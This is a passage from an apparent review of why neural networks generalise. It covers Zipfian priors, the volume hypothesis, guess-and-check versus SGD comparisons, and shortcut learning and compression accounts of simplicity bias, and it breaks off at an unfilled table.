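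With 64 training examples and two possible labels, a prior that gives every labelling the same probability makes P(S) equal to 2^(−64). The right-hand side is then ln 2, and the bound allows an error of about 0.5, which is no better than random guessing. If P(S) is 2^(−20), the limit falls to 1 − 2^(−20/64), or about 0.19. Including the omitted terms would raise these limits somewhat, especially for small training sets.

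Simplicity is linked to the bound through the target function, which fits the training set, so P(S) is at least the target's prior probability. If the target has a complexity of 20 bits and its probability is near 2^(−20), P(S) is at least about 2^(−20). But complexity does not appear in the bound, so any prior that makes the correct labels as probable would give the same guarantee, whether or not it favours simple functions.

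### Zipf's law

One can also rank functions from most to least probable. If a function of complexity K has a probability near 2^(−K), and about 2^K functions are at least as probable, then its rank is about 2^K and its probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one and the third about a third as often. With a slope of a, the probability falls as 1/rank^a, so Zipf's law corresponds to a slope of 1.

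In his thesis, Mingard reports that the priors of many kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and graph networks, follow this law. He drew 100 million random settings of the weights for each network and recorded how it sorted 20 or 100 inputs into two classes. With 20 inputs there are only about a million possible sets of labels, so the sample was large enough to show nearly the whole distribution. The probability of a set was proportional to 1/rank, except among the few most common sets and at the very end of the ranking.

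With 100 inputs, the sample covers only a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible sets, so Mingard used the fact that all the probabilities must add up to 1. If Zipf's law holds at every rank, this fixes the height of the curve as well as its slope. The predicted height matched the sample, whereas an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1 would have made the prediction about seven times too high. The match is indirect evidence that the law continues far beyond the ranks he could observe.

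Mingard and colleagues had already seen a similar decline in perceptrons in 2019, but they also used the name "Zipf's law" for exponents other than 1. The thesis treats perceptrons with binary inputs as an exception because their probabilities fall more slowly than 1/rank.

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, offer a general explanation for why the law is so common. They show that it tends to appear when a few hidden variables influence many observations. For example, suppose we choose a coin's chance of landing heads uniformly between 0 and 1, then toss the coin 20 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so each has probability 1/21. Only one sequence has no heads, but 184,756 sequences have ten, so each of these is far less probable. If we rank the sequences from most to least probable and look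 at the last one in each group of equal probability, its probability multiplied by its rank stays between about 0.1 and 0.3, although the rank rises from two to more than a million. Mingard argues that the outputs of wide random networks depend on hidden variables in a similar way.

The coin example also shows that Zipf's law does not guarantee learning. If we used the tosses to label 20 photographs, the labels would be unrelated to what the photographs show. After seeing some of the labels, a learner could estimate the share of heads but could not predict which of the remaining photographs were labelled heads. Mingard gives a similar example of a prior that follows the law but ignores all structure in the inputs. The law describes how probability falls with rank, but learning also depends on which functions rank near the top. Different architectures rank functions differently, which may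 explain why some suit a given task better than others.

In the thesis abstract, Mingard claims to prove that a Zipfian prior is "a necessary condition for efficient learning". The proof concerns a Bayesian learner whose prior falls as 1/rank^α, and it assumes the best case, where the functions most similar to the target rank highest. If α is below 1 and the learner always sees the same share of the inputs, its error on the unseen inputs stays above a fixed positive lower bound, however many inputs there are. If α is at least 1, the lower bound is zero.

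If the training set contains half of all inputs, his formula gives a minimum of about 0.2 per cent for α = 0.9 and about 29 per cent for α = 0.5. If it contains only a tenth, the minimum for α = 0.9 rises to about 23 per cent. In theory, a prior slightly flatter than Zipf's law can therefore still allow good predictions when the training set covers much of the input space, but it seriously limits them when most inputs are unseen.

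When α is above 1, the learner favours its top-ranked functions so strongly that it fits many other targets poorly. Mingard proves this for learners that allow some training errors. The result does not apply to guess and check, which only accepts functions that make no training errors.

Mingard also tested tanh networks with ten layers of 1,024 neurons on the MNIST digits, sorted into two classes. As σ_w rose, α fell below 1 and the errors on new digits increased. The errors lay between his theoretical lower limit and a PAC-Bayes upper limit. However, he set the upper limit by assuming it was exact at σ_w = 1, so the errors had to match it there.

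These claims are less settled than the 2025 study. The chapter comes from a paper with Sean Ridout and others that the thesis lists as "to be submitted in late 2025". In the chapter, Mingard says more cautiously that a Zipfian prior "may be necessary". His theoretical argument that priors should follow Zipf's law covers kernel methods, while the evidence for networks of ordinary width is experimental.

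### Which targets are simple?

A preference for simple functions helps only when the target is simple. No free lunch theorems show that no learner beats chance on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible targets. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a version of this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a function assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit. Equal numbers of these functions assign each of the k labels to any given unseen input.

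Suppose that a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would expect it to map 0 to 0, but the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three examples and maps 0 to 9. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly 19^15 give each possible answer for 0, so the examples alone provide no reason to prefer one answer.

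The same theorem applies to the three learners that Mingard and colleagues compared. Averaged over all 2^128 targets, the network with σ_w = 1, the one with σ_w = 8 and the unbiased learner all get half of the unseen inputs wrong. The first network does better than this on simple targets, so it must do worse on others. The loss in accuracy is tiny for a typical target because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

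Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument rules out inferring that future problems will probably have simple solutions because past ones did. If every sequence of problems is possible, then whatever the solutions to past problems were, every function is equally common as the solution to the next one. Experience can support a preference for simplicity only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past. Science makes the same assumption, but evidence about existing datasets cannot justify the bias without it.

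Goldblum and colleagues measured how simple real data are by using trained networks to compress the labels in a dataset. Someone who has the inputs and a classifier needs only a correction to each prediction to recover the correct labels. With ten equally common classes, writing out a label takes about 3.3 bits. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the correction takes only −log2(0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The full description length also includes the bits needed to store the classifier.

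Goldblum and colleagues also compressed the networks and included their size in the total. The total was still far smaller than the number of bits needed to write out the labels for most of the tables of data they tried, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. Random labels would almost never compress this well, so the researchers could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the real labels were random.

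They also tested whether convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, could exploit the structure of very different datasets. They rearranged tables about airline delays, advertising clicks and other subjects into images and gave these to the networks. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special relationship, but the networks still learned useful rules that compressed well. A bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new data. This suggests that the networks' bias is useful well beyond photographs.

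If a classifier takes K bits to describe, this bound limits the difference between its error on new data and its error on n training examples to about √(K ln 2 / 2n), apart from a small term for the required confidence. For a classifier of 10,000 bits, the limit is about 26 percentage points with 50,000 examples and 6 with a million. With 1,000 examples, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A highly compressible dataset can therefore still be too complex to learn from a small sample.

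However, the datasets are not a random sample of possible problems. People usually collect labelled data because they expect the inputs to help predict the labels, and benchmarks on which every method fails attract little attention. The compressors are also neural networks, so they most easily detect the kinds of structure that neural networks can learn. The results show that many tasks of interest have such structure, but not that most problems in the world do.

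## Does the bias come from the architecture or from gradient descent?

The Bayesian account explains what guess and check would learn, but engineers mostly train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. One view is that SGD finds each function about as often as guess and check would, so training inherits the bias of random weights. The opposing view is that SGD favours solutions that are rare among random weights, and that networks generalise well because of this extra bias.

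Supporters of the view that the bias comes from the architecture often appeal to the volume hypothesis, which claims that weights that generalise well take up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. If so, even choosing at random from the weights that fit will usually produce a network that generalises well.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients. Every method produced a network that generalised far better than a linear model. They therefore attributed much of the effect to the geometry of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rather than to the training method alone.

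In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They treated a function as the list of labels a network gives to the test images. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random weights, usually stopping each copy as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each list appeared. Guess and check would have taken far too long on these tasks, so they estimated its probability of producing each list using the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network.

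The probability that SGD finds a function correlated closely with the function's Bayesian probability. This held for several kinds of network, on images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. Among functions that fit the training set, the Bayesian probability varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny group with the highest values. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias, while the batch size and optimiser make smaller differences.

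However, a tenfold difference looks small on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, even though it can decide which of the leading functions a network usually learns. A close correlation can therefore coexist with a real difference in accuracy. The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, so Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison does not apply to practical networks.

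### Guess and check on sixteen images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by running guess and check. They showed that bad solutions exist by training a small network to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. To find out how common such solutions are, they repeatedly drew the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1 until it correctly sorted a few images from two classes. At a given level of loss, these random networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. A search method without gradients also gave comparable results. They concluded that good solutions fill more of the weight space than bad ones, and named this the volume hypothesis.

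Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the agreement to the starting weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 give LeNet very large outputs. Once every training label is right, large outputs make the loss almost zero, so the gradients vanish and SGD practically stops. Engineers normally start with much smaller weights. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the average accuracy on new images was:

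- 82.8 per cent for guess and check
- 83.6 per cent for SGD from weights between −1 and 1
- 96.3 per cent for SGD from standard starting weights

The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights does not change which of the two classes it assigns to an input.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already fitted the training images, but SGD improved nearly all of them on new images. SGD tends to increase the margin, which is how far an image can change before the network gives it a different label. Guess and check stops at the first fit, whatever its margin. This suggests that part of SGD's advantage comes from training beyond the first fit, which Mingard and colleagues mostly excluded from their comparison. Longer training may not explain the whole advantage, since SGD still did better at an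 equal level of loss after only one pass through the data.

The second dispute is over how to compare the losses of different networks. Larger weights can reduce a ReLU network's loss without changing any of its labels, so researchers have to correct for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, and guess and check then seemed to improve in wider networks. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest rate at which the output changed with the image, and found the opposite trend. They therefore based their main conclusions on test accuracy, which needs no correction.

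By that measure, extra width helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check. Extra width also didn't change the chance that random weights fitted the training images. Extra depth consistently made guess and check worse and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged. According to Peleg and Hein, width helps because of SGD, while depth hurts because of the architecture.

They suggest that deeper networks fit the training images less often because their random functions are more complex. But a low chance of fitting isn't enough to show greater complexity. In the earlier experiments on Boolean inputs, deep ReLU networks mostly computed constant functions, which are simple and can't fit images from two classes either.

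All these results come from very small training sets. With two classes, uniformly random labels are all correct once in 65,536 tries for 16 images, but only once in about four billion for 32. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, and they leave open whether depth would help guess and check on larger training sets.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied a simpler setting, matrix factorisation, where a model represents one matrix as a product of several others. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as these models become wider, and they believe this is the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that it generalises better as the models become deeper, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers. The effect of depth evidently depends on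 the model and the task.

### Volume as entropy

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used a method from physics to measure volumes of weight space too small to find by random sampling. He applied it to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral, and defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training or test error. Among networks with no training errors, those in the region of highest entropy had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

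Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; final version 2026), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this work to four tasks using methods that physicists developed to simulate molecules. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally did better on new data than those trained with SGD, which Yang and colleagues call a high-entropy advantage. This supports the volume hypothesis more strongly than the results of Chiang and colleagues, because random sampling beat training instead of only matching it. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one regression task it disappeared at a width of 1,000 neurons.

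### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues. They measured volumes for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes. Every weight in their networks was either 1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of weight settings in it. The base network had one convolutional layer and about 76,000 weights. A deeper network had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had about 152,000 weights.

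Guess and check is hopeless here, since random labels match 600 images in ten classes once in 10^600 tries. Pakman and colleagues used Wang–Landau sampling instead. The method estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that give A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set. It starts with the same estimate for every pair of scores and takes a random walk through the weights:

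1. Flip the signs of a few weights and calculate the new scores, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current scores by a factor f, which starts at about 2.7.

Suppose 1,000 times as many settings give a test accuracy of 70 per cent as give 80 per cent. At first the walk spends far more time at 70 per cent. Each visit raises the estimate for that score, which makes the walk less likely to return there. The visits even out when the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000, which is the ratio the researchers want. The program then replaces f with its square root, which makes the corrections finer, and repeats the process until f is below 1.00001.

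Pakman and colleagues split the range of scores into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, with occasional exchanges between walks. The longest run took 645 hours. For networks with no training errors, the estimates peak sharply at one test accuracy, so guess and check would almost certainly find a network with an accuracy close to it.

The table compares this accuracy with the results of training. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on new images for random sampling, gradient descent on the full training set, and SGD, in that order.

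| Dataset | Training images | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
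| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Training beats random sampling by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as the training set grows.

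The lead shrinks mostly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, it grows in four of the 12 comparisons, but by no more than the variation between training runs. On MNIST, the trend reverses if the lead is measured as a ratio of errors. The base network makes 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under full gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rises in the other two networks, but on Fashion-MNIST it falls in all three. So the lead narrows on MNIST partly because both methods make fewer errors overall.

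These results only partly reconcile the earlier studies. They show why an experiment with 16 or 32 images would overstate how much SGD matters with larger training sets. But random sampling never does as well as training in this table, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it did better. Yang and colleagues also did not always use much data, since one of their spiral tasks had only 40 training points. The kind of task and the width of the network probably matter too. Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling usually improved in the wider network, while Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect.

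Binary weights make the counting possible, but they leave out much of ordinary training. Gradient descent can't take small steps between 1 and −1, so the researchers trained a hidden set of continuous weights and used only their signs to compute the outputs. A binary network can't shrink a weight or adjust it slightly to increase the margin, and it has no equivalent of the starting scale that made a large difference in Peleg and Hein's results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large SGD's advantage would be in a continuous network trained on 600 images, or in any network trained on the full 60,000 images of MNIST.

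Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a setting of the weights generalises well depends on the target, so no architecture gives good solutions a large volume for every task. They think an architecture gives simple functions a large volume, so the volume hypothesis holds for tasks with simple targets.

### When a small network could do the job

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) make this argument precise in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They assume that a small teacher network produces the correct labels and that a larger student network learns by guess and check. They prove that the student typically generalises well from a number of examples that depends mainly on the teacher's size.

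This happens because many weight settings compute the same function, just as many sequences fold into each common RNA structure. Suppose a student network with a million binary weights computes the teacher's function whenever 1,000 particular weights have the right values, including those that keep surplus neurons from interfering. The other 999,000 can take any values, so a random guess succeeds with probability at least 2^(−1,000).

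The chance P(S) of fitting the training set is at least 2^−1,000, so with 10,000 examples the PAC-Bayes bound limits the error to about 1,000 × ln 2 / 10,000, or 7 per cent, ignoring smaller terms. Without redundancy, all one million weights would need the right values, and the bound would exceed 100 per cent.

This explains how a network with far more weights than examples can generalise without gradient descent. The theorem assumes that a small teacher exists, which amounts to assuming that the target is simple. It also concerns guess and check, which would need up to 2^1,000 attempts in this example. SGD fits the data in a reasonable time, but the theorem does not establish that it selects among the solutions in the same way.

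### The odds of drawing a language model at random

Neither guess and check nor Wang–Landau sampling is practical for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and measure the size of the region of weights around it where the network behaves almost identically. They move the weights in a random direction until the network's predictions change by more than a small threshold, and record the distance. They combine the distances from many directions to estimate the region's volume, weighted by the distribution of the starting weights. The result is an estimate of the probability that a random draw of starting weights lands in the region.

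For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one, so the estimate is a poor guide to how far one could compress the model. The true probability is probably higher, because a few very long directions account for most of the volume and random directions usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by favouring directions in which the network is less sensitive, but they don't know how much remains. The estimate also covers only one region, although distant weights can compute the same function.

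Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and occupied a smaller region of parameter space, as the volume hypothesis predicts. However, a comparison of two networks doesn't show that SGD reaches regions with probability proportional to their volume.

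Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training draws weights exactly as Bayes' rule would. In a loss valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, gradient descent quickly removes differences between starting weights across the valley but barely reduces those along it. The final weights therefore still depend on where they started, whereas a Bayesian sample would depend only on the prior and the loss. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that SGD ends up in each valley with probability roughly proportional to its volume, even though it does not sample weights within the valley as Bayes' rule would.

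### The order in which networks learn

Gradient descent can learn one part of a task before another, but guess and check has no equivalent because it tests each setting of the weights separately. According to Pakman and colleagues, work from 2017 found that networks tend to learn simple or low-frequency patterns before they memorise noise. Researchers call the faster learning of low frequencies spectral bias.

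A model that is linear in its weights shows how gradient descent can produce a bias. The model's error on each independent pattern k shrinks as e^(−λ_k t), where t is the training time and λ_k measures how strongly the model responds to the pattern. Suppose λ is 0.1 for a slow wave and 0.001 for a fast one. After 50 steps, less than 1 per cent of the slow wave's error remains, compared with 95 per cent of the fast wave's. If the slow wave is enough to fit every training label and training stops there, the model barely learns the fast one.

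In this example, the bias comes from the architecture and the starting weights, which set the values of λ_k, and from gradient descent, which turns those values into an order of learning. Changing the architecture can alter that order, and changing the optimiser can remove it, as the 2026 analysis of spectral gradient descent showed for two-layer linear networks. The question of whether the architecture or gradient descent causes the bias may therefore have no single answer.

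During Pythia's training, the region around the model's weights shrank rapidly at first and then more gradually, as one would expect if the model was moving from simple to complex functions. But any network that learns more detail would probably show the same trend, so these measurements do not establish which patterns Pythia learned first.

In grokking, a network fits its training set early but learns the simple rule that generalises only much later. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare this to a liquid that cools too quickly and hardens into glass before its molecules can form a crystal. In their experiments, the solutions that generalised filled much more volume, but gradient descent got stuck in others. An experimental optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling removed the delay. In this case, the architecture favoured good solutions,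 and gradient descent initially made the result worse.

### When the features change

A network's features are the patterns its hidden neurons respond to. An infinitely wide network can act as a kernel method because each weight moves so little during training that the features don't change. In networks of practical width, the features can adapt to the data, and patterns that were hard to learn at the start may become easy to learn.

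Suppose each input has 100 binary digits, and the label is 1 when two particular digits differ. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so specifying the right one takes only about 12 bits. A method with fixed features that treats all digits alike must weight every pair equally, and it needs on the order of thousands of examples to find the rule. A network that strengthens its response to the two relevant digits can in principle learn the rule from far fewer, because it no longer weights all pairs equally.

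Feature learning therefore limits what the Gaussian process estimates of Mingard and colleagues can explain, since those estimates describe networks whose features do not adapt. It does not contradict Bayes' rule, because guess and check in a finite-width network also keeps only weights that fit the data, and their features can differ greatly from those of a typical random network. But gradient descent reaches its features through a series of steps, each depending on what the network has already learned. The untrained network's prior does not determine how often gradient descent ends at each function.

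## When does a preference for simplicity make predictions worse?

Photographs of cows usually show grass, so a network can do well on them by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks misclassify a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. A learner that prefers simple functions will tend to use a shortcut if it is simpler than the intended feature. An ordinary test set will not reveal this, because it comes from the same source as the training set and its cows stand on grass too.

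### Lines and slabs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. Each example is a list of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first number is a linear feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features. The values of a 5-slab feature fall into five regions that alternate between the two classes, so separating the classes takes four thresholds.

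Any one of the 50 features is enough to classify every example. The researchers tested which features a trained network used by swapping a feature's values at random between examples. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing, while scrambling all the slab features at once had no effect. In one test, a network used only the linear feature and none of the 249 slab features. The slabs could be learned, since networks trained without the linear feature used them to classify every example correctly.

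The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it could not use the digit.

In these datasets the simple feature predicted the class as well as the others did. Shah and colleagues then weakened it by drawing the first number from between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of class, for 10 per cent of the examples. This limits a classifier that uses only this number to 95 per cent accuracy. The other features, now with seven slabs, still predicted the class perfectly. The networks nevertheless did not use the slabs and got 94 to 95 per cent of new examples right, even after a broad search for better training settings. They fitted 98 to nearly 100 per cent of the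 training examples, more than the noisy feature allows, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions.

Shah and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias, but it arises during training. They prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent increases the weights on a linear feature and barely changes those on a 3-slab feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this line of work lacked a general definition of a feature and so relied on partly artificial data.

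A shortcut can also win for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network, and finds that availability can matter more. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with one reliable and one unreliable input to favour the unreliable one:

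β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_c and β_s are the sizes of the reliable and unreliable signals, and α is the share of examples in which the unreliable signal agrees with the label. If α is 95 per cent, the unreliable signal dominates when it is more than about 1.1 times as large as the reliable one. If α is 75 per cent, it must be more than twice as large. Both signals are equally simple here, so shortcut learning alone is not evidence of a preference for simplicity.

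### Learning the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used the influence of activation functions on complexity to find out whether some tasks need a prior of higher complexity. They learned a new activation function for each dataset, in the form of a curve through about 50 points joined by straight lines. The procedure repeats three steps:

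1. Draw random starting weights and split the data into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train the weights on the training part without changing the curve.
3. Adjust the curve to reduce the network's errors on the validation part.

They then trained a new network with the finished curve and compared it with a ReLU network. The procedure selects for accuracy on unseen data and does not use complexity. The researchers measured complexity only afterwards, by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up the rises and falls in the network's output.

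For image classification, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it produced a smooth curve very similar to GELU, which engineers already use widely.

The gains were larger when the network had to predict the class of the same images as a number from 0 to 9, with its output rounded to the nearest class. Accuracy rose from 42.9 to 54.1 per cent on photographs of house numbers and from 16.1 to 22.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only from 76.7 to 79.7 per cent on MNIST and from 73.9 to 75.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions. However, classes such as animals or clothes are numbered arbitrarily, so the correct output jumps between unrelated values. This numbering makes the task complex, so the gains may not carry over to predicting a price or a temperature.

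Tables of data are a more natural case. On 16 real datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort examples by testing individual columns in sequence. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. It let the network's output jump at particular values in a column, which helps when, for example, the answer changes abruptly from one day of the week to the next. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some it was low.

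The largest improvements came on algorithmic tasks such as addition modulo 27, where ReLU networks show grokking, meaning they generalise only long after fitting the training data. A learned activation function made the network generalise about ten times faster and almost eliminated this delay. The researchers also learned a single function for 22 such tasks and scored it by how close it came to the best accuracy or speed on each. It averaged 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

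On images that combined digits and photographs, now with ten classes, the ReLU network again used only the digits. With a learned activation function, the network used the photographs instead, but after enough training it relied mainly on the digits. To learn this function, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the method works only if someone already knows which feature is reliable.

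All these networks were small. A function learned for one dataset often did not suit another, and in the class-number task it beat ReLU on a different dataset in only four of 12 cases. Complexity also does not explain all the gains, because on the house numbers ReLU and learned functions gave different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

### Short rules with many exceptions

Whether a shortcut is worth using may depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. As when Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels, the description consists of a rule and the corrections to its predictions. For N examples, the total expected length is

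L(p) + N × (average of −log2 p(y|x)),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and p(y|x) is the probability the rule gives to the correct label y for input x. The cost of the rule is fixed, but the cost of the corrections grows with the number of examples.

Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds. The background gives the right answer for 80 per cent of the photographs, and the bird's body for 95 per cent. A third rule also recognises where each photograph was taken, exploits the habits of the birds there, and is right 99 per cent of the time. With invented costs for the three rules, the total lengths in bits are:

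| Rule | Cost of the rule | Corrections per label | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.72 | 822 | 7,319 | 72,293 |
| Body | 1,000 | 0.29 | 1,286 | 3,864 | 29,640 |
| Body and place | 5,000 | 0.08 | 5,081 | 5,808 | 13,079 |

With 1,000 examples, the background rule gives the shortest total description despite its many exceptions. The body rule takes 900 more bits to state but saves about 0.44 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. The third rule takes another 4,000 bits to state and saves about 0.21 more bits per label, so it gives the shortest total description after about 19,500 examples.

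Only the body rule will still work in a new place. With more data, the learner therefore first drops a shortcut and later adopts a complex cue that is just as unreliable. Between these two points, limited data protects the learner because the complex cue does not yet improve the fit enough to justify its complexity. This happens only if the extra data comes from the same places. Photographs from more varied places would make the background less predictive, so the learner would drop the shortcut sooner.

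Marty and colleagues tested this on small images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one environment large digits were red and small ones green, and in the other the colours were reversed. The researchers tested the two transitions separately:

- **From shortcut to digit.** Three-quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone predicted 75 per cent of the labels, while the digit's shape predicted them all.
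- **From digit to complex cue.** The environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and 15 per cent of the labels did not match the digit. A column of 32 pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the environment and then read the label from the colour.

The researchers treated a rule as simple if a network could learn it from few examples. To measure this, they scrambled every feature except the one the rule uses and trained networks on more and more examples. Each network predicted the labels of the next batch, and the researchers added up the extra bits it needed compared with the final network. For example, if each of the first 100 labels takes 0.8 extra bits, each of the next 100 takes 0.4, and the rest take none, the rule's complexity is 80 + 40 = 120 bits.

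They then trained new networks with all the features available and found the number of examples at which each network switched from one feature to another. Both switches were close to the predicted points, but they were gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones. Across many versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks stopped using colour after fewer examples when it was less reliable, and they started using pixel patterns after more examples when more patterns were added.

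This strongly supports the trade-off, but gives weaker support for a preference for short programs. The penalty for each rule comes from how fast a network learns it, and the theory then predicts the behaviour of the same kind of network. The networks were also small, and each rule used a separate set of features, whereas real features overlap.

The account helps to explain the extreme results of Shah and colleagues. When a digit and a vehicle both predict every label, the digit leaves no exceptions to encode, so switching to the vehicle wouldn't shorten the description, however many images there are. In their noisy dataset, the linear feature gives no information about 10 per cent of the labels, which adds about 0.1 bits per label on average. If the slab rule took 5,000 more bits to describe than the linear rule, it would shorten the total description only after 50,000 examples, even if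 far fewer were enough to learn it on its own. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Exceptions to a shortcut can also gain influence during a single training run. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), examples that follow the shortcut contribute less to each gradient step once the network has fitted them. In capable networks, the exceptions can then have enough influence to overcome the preference for the shortcut.

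### Image classification, task by task

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* varied the strength of the preference in CLIP, a much larger model from OpenAI that matches images with text. The researchers measured the preference for simplicity as the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse patterns (low frequencies) to its sensitivity to fine detail (high frequencies). They measured each sensitivity by gradually blending the coarse or fine part of one image into another and recording how much the model's output changed. To vary the preference, they smoothed the ReLU neurons in two convolutional versions of CLIP and rescaled the layer normalisation in a transformer version.

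The table gives results for the smaller convolutional version after further training on CIFAR-10. Lower values of β mean smoother neurons, and β = 1 is ordinary ReLU.

| Measure | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
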